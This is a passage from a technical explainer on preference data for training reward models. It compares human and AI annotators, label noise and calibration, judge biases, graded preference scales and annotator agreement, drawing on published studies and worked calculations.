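| HH-RLHF | About 160,000 pairs | Two responses from Anthropic's models | One crowdworker's choice per pair |
| SHP | About 385,000 pairs | Two Reddit replies | Pooled votes on each reply |
| UltraFeedback | About 64,000 prompts, four responses each | Responses from various language models | GPT-4's ratings of each response |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 26 million pairs kept out of 40 million | Almost all from language models | One label per pair, after mixed checking |

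None of these data sets includes several independent labels for each pair, so agreement rates must come from separate checks. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the HH-RLHF crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The screened team of about 40 contractors that OpenAI hired for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had labelled none of the training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

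The rate at which annotators agree limits how confident a calibrated model can be. If a share $q$ of annotators prefers the more popular response in a pair, two random annotators agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. An agreement rate of 72.6% implies a $q$ of about 0.84 if this share is the same for every pair, and a lower average if it varies. No model could correctly predict these annotators' choices more than 84% of the time. A reward model that gives its preferred responses an average probability of 0.95 on such data is therefore overconfident by at least 11 percentage points, however well it ranks the responses.

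### Random disagreement and systematic error

Some label errors have nothing to do with the content of the responses, such as a slip of the mouse. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators prefers response A, and a share $\varepsilon$ of all labels gets reversed at random. The share of labels for A becomes

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

If 30% of labels are reversed, a preference probability of 0.95 becomes 0.68 and one of 0.60 becomes 0.54. Every probability moves towards 0.5, but none crosses it unless more than half of the labels are reversed. A reward model that learns these probabilities still ranks the responses correctly, but with smaller reward gaps. For the pair that started at 0.95, the gap shrinks from 2.94 to 0.75.

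Even when nobody makes a mistake, differences in taste also bring the share of labels for either response closer to 0.5, and a calibrated model should reproduce that share.

Systematic errors follow some feature of the responses, so a reward model can learn them. Suppose an AI judge always picks the longer response, while people prefer the longer one in only 40% of pairs. A reward model trained on the judge's labels might give the longer response a 98% probability of being preferred. That is 2 percentage points off the judge's labels but 58 points off people's choices. More labels from the same judge would push the probability closer to 100% and increase the error against people's choices.

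A judge's consistency can make a reward model overconfident even if the judge has no bias. If people split 60/40 between two responses, a judge that always picks the majority's choice will pick the same response every time. Training on its choices pushes the predicted probability for that response towards 1 instead of 0.6, although the ranking is still correct. An annotator's consistency is therefore no evidence that training on its labels will produce probabilities that match people's preferences.

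In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) measured position bias by having three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model compare summaries, then repeating each comparison with the order swapped. The largest model chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest in 56%. In these cases, the largest nearly always favoured the first position, while the smaller two favoured the second. Position bias is a systematic error by the judge, but if the order is random, it reaches the reward model as random noise, because the reward model scores each response separately, without information about its position. The bias does lasting harm if the order is related to the content, such as when the stronger model's response always comes first. Lee and colleagues averaged the results from the two orders, which turns a purely positional choice into a label near 0.5.

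Earlier studies cited in *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that AI judges favour long responses and heavy formatting, and people may do so too. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, training on either human or AI feedback made summaries about a quarter longer. Human evaluators preferred these summaries to the original model's 73% of the time with human feedback and 71% with AI feedback. Adjusting for length cut these figures to 61% and 59%, though some of the extra length may have been useful, so the drop may not be due to bias alone. On SHP, neither kind of feedback gave a meaningful improvement after a correction for length.

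A reward model would also learn an AI judge's preference for its own style, especially if the judge labels its own responses. Liu and colleagues found strong biases that differed between language models, and combined the judgments of several models to limit the influence of any one.

Human labels can also be systematically wrong. *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's study of AI feedback on harmlessness, notes that its earlier crowdworkers had been asked only to choose the more harmless response. That instruction probably favoured evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". When Liu and colleagues trained a reward model only on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, it agreed with human votes from Chatbot Arena on 41.9% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. A learned preference for evasive answers might explain a result reliably below 50%, which random noise alone can't produce.

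### Reversing labels on purpose

Shen and colleagues tested random errors directly, in an early study of how preference data sets affect reward models. They used four data sets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, LMSYS (votes by Chatbot Arena users) and SafeRLHF (a safety data set). They trained reward models from four base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a growing share of the training pairs.

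They describe accuracy as unaffected until 30 to 40% of the labels are reversed. The table shows the share of its peak accuracy on held-out pairs that each model kept when 30% of the labels were reversed.

| Training data | Opt-350m | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
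| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

"Unaffected" overstates some of these results. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so a model can keep most of its accuracy while losing most of what it learned. If peak accuracy were 70%, keeping 93.3% of it would leave about 65%, but keeping 78.9% would leave about 55%, which is 5 points above chance.

Reversing 30% of labels at random leaves the majority on the same side, which explains the robustness to such errors, but it shrinks the majority's lead to 40% of its original size. For close pairs, detecting the smaller lead with the same reliability takes about six times as many labels. Random errors therefore do more harm in a data set with weak preferences or few similar examples.

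The predicted probabilities changed as the formula would suggest, gathering around 0.5 as the noise increased. For models trained on UltraFeedback, ECE on RewardBench fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% reversed. (Shen and colleagues computed it with flipped copies of the test pairs.)

The lower ECE doesn't make the noisy labels better. Suppose a model gives every preferred response a probability of 0.95 and is right on 76.7% of pairs, so its ECE is 0.183. Reversing 30% of the training labels would lower its predictions to 0.68 under the formula. If it still ranked 76.7% of pairs correctly, its ECE would drop to 0.087, almost exactly matching the reported fall. The model would now be underconfident instead of overconfident, and no better at ranking responses. A developer who wants smaller score gaps can shrink the scores after training and keep the clean labels.

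The Llama2-7B column is weak evidence that human labels are more fragile than GPT-4's. The model kept 78.9% on HH-RLHF, which people labelled, and 93.3% on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, but it kept 94.6% on LMSYS, which people also labelled. Llama2-7B-chat, which had already been trained on part of HH-RLHF, kept 92.7% on that data set.

The data sets differ in more than the annotator. Shen and colleagues measured how similar the two responses in each pair were and found far more near-matches in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback. Such pairs are probably harder for anyone to label. The prompts also differ, and their relevance to the test could matter more than the amount of data, since 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Comparing these data sets therefore cannot isolate the effect of the annotator.

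The source of the test labels can reverse the ranking of two reward models. Liu and colleagues trained one reward model on UltraFeedback and another on about 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. On RewardBench, the UltraFeedback model scored 85.0% and the Chatbot Arena model 74.5%. On the human preference part of PPE, which also comes from Chatbot Arena, the UltraFeedback model scored 64.4% and the Chatbot Arena model 69.4%.

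### Two sets of labels for the same pairs

A fair comparison of human and AI annotators requires both to label the same pairs of responses. Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 to relabel human preference data for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They used PaLM 2's averaged probabilities as soft labels. They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and tested both on held-out human labels.

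| Task | AI labels that match human labels (best prompt) | Accuracy after training on human labels | Accuracy after training on AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 78.0% | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Helpful dialogue | 69.1% | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 72.1% | 69.7% |

On summaries, the judge agreed with human annotators 78% of the time, but Lee and colleagues measured this only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident. Those pairs are probably easier, so the figure may not be comparable to the 73 to 77% agreement between human annotators on that data set.

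Reward models trained on human labels were more accurate than those trained on AI labels on every task, with the widest margin in helpful dialogue. Part of this advantage comes from the test, since the same pool of annotators produced the human training labels and the test labels, and any quirks they share count as correct. The advantage didn't carry over to the language models trained with these rewards. Evaluators liked the two versions equally on summaries and helpful dialogue. On harmless dialogue, they rated 88% of responses harmless from the model trained with AI feedback and 76% from the one trained with human feedback. The crowdworkers' choices may have been a poor guide to what the evaluators considered harmless.

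Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model on human and AI summary labels combined, and found no improvement over human labels alone. AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. They reported accuracy and the quality of the final responses, which don't show whether the reward models trained on AI labels gave the right probabilities for people's choices.

*Constitutional AI* used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and a language model's labels on 182,831 pairs for harmlessness. For each pair, Anthropic gave the model one of 16 written principles, such as choosing what a wise and ethical person would say, and asked it to answer A or B. The model's probabilities for the two answers became the training target. These soft labels worked much better than rounding each one to 0 or 1, and Anthropic suspected this was because they were fairly well calibrated. But the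 calibration test used questions with a designated better answer, so it didn't measure whether a label of 0.7 matches a 70/30 split among people.

When the model reasoned before answering, its probabilities ended up near 0 or 1. Other judges that reason first have the same problem. Anthropic limited the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, which gave better results than 0.2 to 0.8. This made training more stable, but it can't have restored the true probabilities. Even a pair on which everybody would agree gets a target of at most 0.6, which corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.41.

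### Pairs that divide people

Soft labels from an AI judge would be more useful if the judge were less certain about pairs on which human annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues examined this with two data sets, MultiPref (10,000 pairs with four human annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs with three to five each). After they set aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

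They then read samples of these pairs to find the causes. Differences over length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and unclear prompts in about a fifth of each. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24%, so most of the disagreement would remain even if annotators were more careful. *Beyond the Binary* also traces disagreement to the pairs themselves, especially prompts with several correct answers and responses that paraphrase each other.

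An AI judge's verdicts barely reflected disagreement among human annotators. Zhang and colleagues used a standard judging prompt that allows ties. On MultiPref, the judge declared a winner in 73.1% of the pairs where annotators agreed on a preference and in 73.8% of the pairs where they disagreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 64.6% and 57.3%, a small difference in the right direction.

When people disagreed about whether a model should comply with a risky request, the judge picked the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Among refusals, it favoured those that suggested professional help and marked down those that plainly stated that the model could not comply. A reward model trained on this judge's safety labels would learn these preferences as though people agreed on them.

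Merging human labels can lose the same information. Zhang and colleagues trained one Bradley-Terry reward model on MultiPref's majority votes and another on every individual label. On pairs where annotators agreed, the average probability for the chosen response was 0.79 with majority votes and 0.67 with all labels. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, the averages were 0.66 and 0.58, respectively.

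Keeping every label thus moved the probabilities towards 0.5 for agreed pairs as well as ties, but didn't teach the model which pairs were divisive. When Zhang and colleagues used small reward gaps to identify divisive pairs, both models did slightly worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.458 and 0.438. A model that predicted a spread of rewards for each response reached 0.615 with about the same ranking accuracy. Learning where people disagree requires individual labels, but a single score per response may not be able to represent that disagreement.

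Some data sets remove disagreement before training. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collects three to five labels per pair, keeps the three that agree most, and rounds their average. If five annotators give +2, +2, +1, −1 and −2, the result is +2 and the two negative labels are dropped. This protects against careless annotators, but a model trained on the result cannot learn that two of the five preferred the other response. Removing contested pairs may not improve the final language model either. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) found that, for summarisation, reward models trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels led to better results.

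### Mixed curation and routing

Human labels are costly and AI labels can be systematically wrong, so developers increasingly divide the work between people and models. In the first of two stages, Liu and colleagues had people verify a small set of pairs with the help of search engines and language models. The team trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs, tested it on the human-verified ones, and looked for new pairs similar to those the model got wrong. A group of language models labelled the new pairs, with up to eight similar human-labelled examples in the prompt. The team repeated this cycle eight times.

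The second stage needed no further human work. One filter kept a pair if its existing label agreed with a reward model trained only on human-verified data and with either the AI judges or the best reward model from the first stage.

To compare the methods, Liu and colleagues relabelled their human-verified pairs in four ways and counted how often the new labels matched the originals.

| Who labelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
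|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

The original annotators could consult language models and saw AI-written guidelines for each pair, which may favour the methods that combine people and AI. That can't explain why language models alone did worst, trailing unaided people by 6 points on objective pairs and by 13 on subjective ones.

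In a separate experiment on reward models, filtering new data with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points. Human annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised it by 0.4 points, and those with guidelines, search engines and AI assistants raised it by 3.2. Most of the benefit of human curation came from the information these guidelines and tools gave annotators.

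These gains are in accuracy, and the method could worsen calibration. Annotators skipped pairs they couldn't decide between, and the filters dropped labels that disagreed with existing models, so the data has fewer close calls. A developer who needs probabilities should test a model trained on such data against an unfiltered sample of human labels.

Another option is to choose a human or AI annotator for each pair. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2024) describes a model, trained on human and AI labels for the MultiPref pairs, that predicts how well a given mixture of the two will work. Using these predictions to assign pairs to people or AI produced better reward models than using either source alone. Prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns benefited most from human labels.

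A third approach treats AI labels as biased measurements of human preferences and corrects them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes recent work that combines many AI labels with a few high-quality human labels, with proven guarantees for recovering human preferences. For calibration, this seems the most promising use of a small budget for human labels, because even a modest random sample can show, for example, that people prefer a response only 70% of the time when an AI judge gives it a 0.9 probability of being preferred.

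### Annotators for subjective, factual and safety tasks

For subjective tasks, such as judging creative writing or how long an answer should be, the evidence favours human annotators drawn from the intended users. AI judges are weakest on these tasks, and they pick a winner about as often when people disagree as when they agree. One label per pair is enough for most of the data if annotators are assigned at random, but a subset needs repeated labels to measure disagreement. Developers should keep every label, including the dissenting ones.

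For factual tasks, access to evidence matters more than whether the annotator is human. Crowdworkers who don't check facts reward answers with broken links, and language models alone matched only 75% of Liu and colleagues' verified labels on objective pairs. An AI judge that can search or run code is a sensible first choice, with specialists for questions it can't settle. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, for instance, required annotators to have relevant degrees for science questions and work experience for programming. If the answer can be verified, a probability near 1 is a reasonable target, though it then refers to correctness, not popularity.

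Safety tasks depend on a written policy. With one, AI labels can work well, as the harmlessness results of Lee and colleagues and *Constitutional AI* suggest. The judge's unrounded probabilities are then better targets than its choices alone. People should still label borderline requests, because the judge in Zhang and colleagues' study leaned towards compliance on those. These annotators need the same policy as the judge. Without it, their labels may reward evasiveness, as the HH-RLHF labels probably did.

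## Choosing how finely to grade preferences

After choosing annotators, a developer decides which answers they can give. Annotators can pick a response or call a tie, and many projects also ask how much better one response is. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had annotators rate one response as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. They left out ties so that annotators would look harder at small differences, but let them mark both responses as invalid. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* notes that Meta's annotators used four levels of strength for Llama 3.

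Annotators can also rate the two responses separately, and the difference between the ratings serves as the grade. Or they can rate each response on several attributes, as HelpSteer2's annotators did when they scored every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

| Format | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | A better | Whether the difference is large or small |
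| Three levels | Tie | How large the difference is when there is one |
| Four or more levels | A slightly better | Why A is better |
| Separate ratings | A gets 4 out of 5, B gets 4 out of 5 | Differences too small to change a rating |
| Attribute ratings | A gets 5 for correctness and 2 for coherence | How much each attribute matters overall |

For HelpSteer2, the same annotators rated responses separately and gave direct preferences between them. Differences in helpfulness ratings correlated strongly with the direct preferences (0.90), but when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry models trained on preference pairs derived from separate ratings were relatively weak. A reward model trained on all five rated attributes ranked responses no better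 than one trained on helpfulness alone, scoring 92.4% on RewardBench compared with 93.0%.

### Strength, confidence and expected agreement

An annotator who answers "slightly better" might mean that the difference in quality is small, that they aren't sure which response is better, or that they expect many people to disagree. Often one of these is true without the others.

| Pair | Strength of preference | Annotator's confidence | Share who would agree |
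|---|---|---|---|
| The responses are identical except for a typo in B | Slight | High | Nearly everyone |
| A is a rhyming poem, B is in free verse, and the annotator loves rhyme | Large | High | Perhaps half |
| The responses give different doses of a drug, and the annotator has no medical training | Large, if one dose is dangerous | Low | Nearly all doctors |

The Bradley-Terry model needs the share of people who would agree with a preference, but most instructions have annotators rate how strong the preference is. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* proposes attaching a percentage of agreement to each phrase on the rating scale, so that annotators know what they are estimating. Its annotation guideline sets "slightly better" at 75%, while the lay summary on its conference page uses 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these percentages correspond to reward gaps of 1.10 and 0.41, so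 the choice of percentage changes the gap by a factor of almost three.

### Why finer labels can help

The theory in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* starts from a condition that it calls marginal unbiasedness. Let $p$ be the share of the population that prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and let $Z$ be a label between 0 and 1. The condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid x, y_1, y_2] = p.$$

The condition is that if many annotators labelled the same pair, their labels would average to the population's preference. A binary label from a randomly chosen annotator meets it automatically, because the share of 1s is the share of people who prefer $y_1$. Finer labels meet it only if people's grades happen to average to that share.

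For a reward gap $\Delta$, the loss on a label $Z$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(Z) = -Z\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-Z)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big).$$

This is linear in $Z$, so its expected value depends only on the average label, $p$. Every unbiased scale therefore has the same expected loss, and for $p = 0.8$ that loss is lowest at a gap of 1.39 whether annotators have two levels or twenty. The scale does affect the noise in training, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is $\sigma(\Delta) - Z$, which makes each training step as noisy as the label.

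Suppose $p$ lies between two neighbouring levels, $a$ and $b$, and annotators use only those two, in proportions that make the average label equal $p$. The variance of the label is then $(p-a)(b-p)$. For a true preference of 0.8, this gives the following results.

| Available levels | Labels given | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 (80%), 0 (20%) | 0.16 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 (60%), 0.5 (40%) | 0.06 |
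| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 1 (20%), 0.75 (80%) | 0.01 |
| Any scale that includes 0.8 | 0.8 (100%) | 0 |

The average of $n$ independent binary labels has a variance of $0.16/n$, so one three-level label on this pair is worth about 2.7 binary ones. The ratio is at least 2 for every pair on which people disagree. However, the returns from adding levels diminish quickly. Halving the distance between levels divides the largest possible variance by four, so it falls from 0.25 with two levels to 0.0625 with three and about 0.016 with five.

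The position of the levels matters as well as their number. On a pair that splits people evenly, the three-level scale has no variance, because everyone can choose 0.5. A four-level scale of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 has a variance of 0.0625 on the same pair. Leaving out the tie, as Wang and colleagues did, is meant to encourage extra attention, but that benefit has to be weighed against the added variance on close pairs.

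*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* also proves that finer unbiased feedback reduces Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random noise in a sample of a given size. Lower complexity puts a tighter limit on how much worse a model can perform on new data than on its training data. The theorem concerns that limit, so it doesn't predict how much a particular reward model will improve. It also doesn't apply if the grades are biased.

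To support the unbiasedness condition, the paper cites the wisdom of the crowd, specifically Francis Galton's *Vox Populi*, in which visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox and were very accurate on average. The analogy is only partly convincing, because the visitors all knew they were guessing a weight, whereas annotators who see the words "slightly better" may each be estimating something different.

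### The experiments with simulated grades

To test the theory, the experimenters trained reward models from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using binary labels, three levels, five levels or exact probabilities. They ran each setting five times. Finer labels improved learning both on data like the training set and on other data. The Llama model's average accuracy on RewardBench was as follows.

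| Training labels | RewardBench accuracy | Share of the gain from exact probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 0% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 67% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 83% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 100% |

Most of the improvement came from adding the tie, in line with the diminishing returns in the theory.

A second experiment varied the share of tied pairs in the training data. Including some ties helped, but the results were mixed and don't show that more ties are better. This is expected because a tie has a target of 0.5, so its loss is lowest when both responses get the same score. A model can learn from some ties which differences don't matter, which keeps it from exaggerating small ones. But a model trained only on ties could minimize its loss by giving every response the same score.

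These gains in accuracy are real, but the grades came from a reward model, not from people. The experimenters treated the probabilities from Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a reward model that led RewardBench, as the population's preferences and drew the binary labels at random from them. If the Skywork model gave a response a probability of 0.8, the binary label favoured the other response 20% of the time. The model trained on exact probabilities was given 0.8 as its label.

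The 5.2-point gap between binary labels and exact probabilities therefore mostly measures how much those random draws hurt. Training on exact probabilities is distillation, in which a small model learns to copy a larger one. Copying RewardBench's top model more faithfully should raise a model's score on RewardBench. The unbiasedness condition also held by construction, so the experiment confirms that finer labels help when the condition holds but doesn't test whether it holds for people.

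Some evidence also suggests that the Skywork model's probabilities poorly reflect how much people disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested it on MultiPref, which has four human annotators per pair. The model gave its favoured response an average probability of 0.84 on pairs where the annotators agreed on a preference, and still 0.76 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. Its reward gaps were no better than chance at identifying pairs that divided people (AUROC 0.494).

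Under the three-level rule above, a simulated annotator calls a tie with probability $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the favoured response. With the Skywork model's averages, simulated annotators would call a tie on 48% of the pairs that most people considered tied and on 32% of the pairs where people agreed on a winner. The difference between these two rates is much larger for real annotators.

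### How well people agree on strength

If grades carry information about a pair, different annotators should give the same pair similar grades. The usual measure is the quadratic-weighted version of Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference between two annotators' labels on the same pair}}{\text{average squared difference expected by chance}},$$

where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A disagreement between −3 and +3 counts for far more than one between +1 and +2.

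| Data | Labels included | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | All | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2, differences between separate ratings | All | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | All | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Three closest labels per pair, without widely spread pairs | 0.843 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | The same, without pairs that average to zero | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Three closest labels per pair, without widely spread pairs | 0.890 |

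Before any filtering, agreement is moderate at best. Wang and colleagues conclude that it is hard to get annotators to agree on both the direction and the strength of a preference. Agreement is higher for direct comparisons than for separate ratings, which fits their view that annotators make finer distinctions when they judge two responses against each other, although the two calculations may not cover exactly the same pairs.

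The filter guarantees much of the high agreement in the filtered figures. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the labels that remain for a pair can't be more than 2 points apart, so their average squared difference is at most 2.7. The final grades have a standard deviation of 1.95, which implies an average squared difference of about 7.6 between the grades of unrelated pairs. On these numbers, kappa would be about 0.65 even if every remaining pair had the largest disagreement the filter allows. The raw kappa of 0.489 is a better guide to how reliable one annotator's grade is.

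Little disagreement about which response is better remains after filtering. Labels within 2 points of each other can favour opposite responses only if they are −1 and +1, and any mixture of three such labels averages to 0 after rounding. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 22% of the pairs averaged to zero, including cases where two annotators slightly preferred one response and the third slightly preferred the other. Both projects leave these zero pairs out of reward model training, so in every remaining pair, all the labels kept favour the same response. A grade of +2 instead of +1 then reflects only how strongly those annotators felt, not how many people would disagree.

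Grades can also depend on who collects them. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, most grades cluster around −2 and +2 in the general, science and code parts, but around 0 in the multilingual part. Scale AI supplied the annotators for the first three parts, and a different vendor supplied the multilingual annotators. The paper suggests that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments. It also suggests that the multilingual prompts were easier, because they came from ShareGPT, an older collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

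Neither explanation fits all the data. The code prompts also came from ShareGPT, but their grades cluster around −2 and +2. In HelpSteer2-Preference, grades cluster around 0 even though Scale AI supplied the annotators there too. Whatever the cause, these distributions give developers reason to doubt that "+2" should be assigned the same probability in every data set.

Weak grades may be the least reliable. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Most of that difference came from "slightly better", which they chose for the second response in 18.5% of pairs and for the first in 14.8%. It seems likely that some annotators who saw no real difference, and could not choose a tie, picked the response they had read last. Another possible explanation is that stronger models wrote more of the second responses, but then one would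 expect the imbalance to appear in the stronger grades too, where it was only 1.4 points.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of whether human grades help. It trains reward models on MultiPref, using a signal of preference strength to rank the comparisons so that stronger preferences get larger reward gaps. It compares several such signals with ordinary training on binary preferences, averaging the results over 30 runs.

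Using the annotators' own grades ("slight" or "clear") raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414). Using agreement among the four annotators of each pair raised it by 3.0 points. Annotators' response times, which psychologists often use as a sign of preference strength, didn't help.

Kaufmann and colleagues compared each annotator's grades only with that annotator's other grades, so different grading habits can't explain the small gain. They suggest that the gain was small because self-reported strength is noisy, and because the method could use only groups of pairs with different grades, which were limited because one grade was much more common. The size of the gain also depends on the loss function. With HelpSteer2-Preference, one loss function that used the grades improved RewardBench accuracy by 1.2 points over binary training,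 and another didn't improve it.

Finer labels also take more effort to collect, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out. For a pair with a true preference of 0.8, the variance formula implies that an unbiased three-level label is worth at most roughly 2.7 times the cost of a binary one. But the result on MultiPref suggests that real grades are worth much less than this, and that the extra money may be better spent on a second or third annotator.

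### Ratings from AI judges

An AI judge can use a scale of any length at no extra cost, but may not use it consistently. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models use long-term memories, tried scales of 5 to 10 points with three judge models on 30 samples. All three gave the same rating in 40% of cases on the 5-point scale and in 13% on the 10-point scale.

This comparison exaggerates the problem, since exact matches become rarer on any longer scale. Three judges rating at random would all match 4% of the time with 5 points and 1% with 10. Adjusted for the length of the scale, the spread of the ratings grew only from 0.073 to 0.088. With 30 samples, that difference is weak evidence that judges are worse at using 10 points, but there is no sign that the extra points improved anything.

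In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The intraclass correlation between the average human and average AI ratings, which is 1 when the ratings match exactly, was 0.853 for 0–5, 0.805 for 0–10 and 0.840 for 0–100.

Raters could use fractions on all three scales, so each allowed equally fine ratings. The experiment therefore tested the range of numbers and does not show that coarser scales are better. If fineness were harmful, 0–100 should not have beaten 0–10. The best range also varied by task. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, 0–10 did best, although with only 25 items the order could easily be due to chance.

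The type of task mattered more than the range of the scale. On the 0–5 scale, the AI judges' reliability as a group was 0.969 for rating how similar two sentences were in meaning, but 0.632 on MT-Bench and 0.573 for summaries. The students' reliability was 0.899 on MT-Bench and 0.930 for summaries. So the AI judges were least consistent on the open-ended tasks, where developers most need preference labels.

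Judges also tend to use only part of a scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), chosen responses often got more than 8 out of 10, rejected ones got only slightly less, and ties were common. If a judge gave 60% of responses an 8, 30% a 9 and 10% a 7, two responses with independent ratings would tie 46% of the time. The scale would nominally have ten levels but effectively between two and three. Because these ties occur only because the judge gives so many responses the same score, they are not evidence that people would be evenly split.

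One remedy is to use the judge's probabilities for each possible rating instead of the single number it writes. A judge that gives 8 a probability of 0.6 and 9 a probability of 0.4 has an average rating of 8.4, which can separate a response from one with an average of 8.1. This makes the ratings finer but doesn't remove their bias, and a difference of 0.3 still has no fixed relation to the share of people who prefer the higher-rated response.

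Despite these problems, separate ratings may identify the better response more often than pairwise choices do. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten language models on up to three sets of human preferences. The models' ratings agreed with people more often than their pairwise choices did in all 28 cases. On summaries, GPT-4's ratings agreed with people 76.1% of the time, compared with 72.9% for its pairwise choices. The figures were 73.8% and 73.7% on helpfulness, and 79.1% and 55.6% on harmlessness.

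This is the opposite of what Wang et al. found with human annotators, and position bias may be the reason. He et al. asked the judge to compare each pair in both orders and averaged the agreement, so a judge that always picked the first response would score 50%. Position bias can't affect a judge that rates one response at a time. Combining the judge's probabilities from both orders before choosing a winner might remove much of the difference. The treatment of tied ratings also matters, since leaving them out would exclude the pairs that are hardest to separate by rating.

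### When extra levels add noise

Annotators' uncertainty about which level to pick is not by itself a reason to use fewer levels. Suppose annotators estimate the share of people who would prefer one response to another, and their estimates are right on average with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The variance of each estimate is then 0.04, compared with 0.16 for a binary label on a pair where 80% of people prefer the same response.

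Bias does more damage than noise because more data doesn't remove it. Suppose 95% of people prefer the response without a typo, but all of them call it "slightly better", and the developer converts this to 0.75. The squared error is 0.04 for every label. A binary label has a slightly larger expected squared error, 0.0475, but averaging the labels for ten similar pairs reduces it to about 0.005, while averaging graded labels leaves the error at 0.04. A model trained on the grades would learn to predict 0.75 and would be underconfident by 20 percentage points.

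For human annotators, a reasonable starting point is five levels, with a tie and two strengths of preference in each direction. In theory, five levels already remove most of the noise, and there is little evidence that people can use more levels consistently. The instructions should tell annotators to estimate what share of the intended users would prefer each response, since the reward model has to predict that share. If the budget allows only one improvement over plain binary labels, collecting repeated labels on some of the pairs is safer than adding levels.

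A pilot can show whether the grades are meaningful. Two annotators label the same pairs independently, and the developer checks how often the second prefers the same response as the first, for each grade the first gave. Suppose the second prefers the same response in 62% of pairs the first graded "slightly better", 80% of those graded "better" and 83% of those graded "much better", with 300 pairs per grade. The difference between 80% and 83% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the pilot gives no good reason to keep "better" and "much better" as separate grades. When the first annotator marks a tie, the second should favour each response about equally often.

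Using these percentages as training targets would count the disagreement twice. Suppose labels are binary, 80% of people prefer A in a particular pair, and two annotators agree on 70% of all pairs. If the developer set the target for the preferred response to 0.7, annotators would produce a target of 0.7 for A in 80% of cases and 0.3 in the other 20%, which averages 0.62 instead of 0.80. To meet the unbiasedness condition, the developer has to assign each grade a number such that the average over many annotators of the same pair equals the share who prefer A. Finding these numbers requires a subset of pairs with many labels each.

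## Training a reward model on graded labels

Once the pairs have grades, the developer has to choose a loss function that uses them. This choice affects accuracy and determines whether the logistic function still turns a reward gap into the right preference probability.

If an annotator calls response A "slightly better" than response B and the reward model scores A higher by 1, the plain Bradley-Terry loss is $-\log\sigma(1) = 0.313$. The loss would be the same if the annotator had called A "much better", because it ignores the grade.

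### Margins, weights and soft labels

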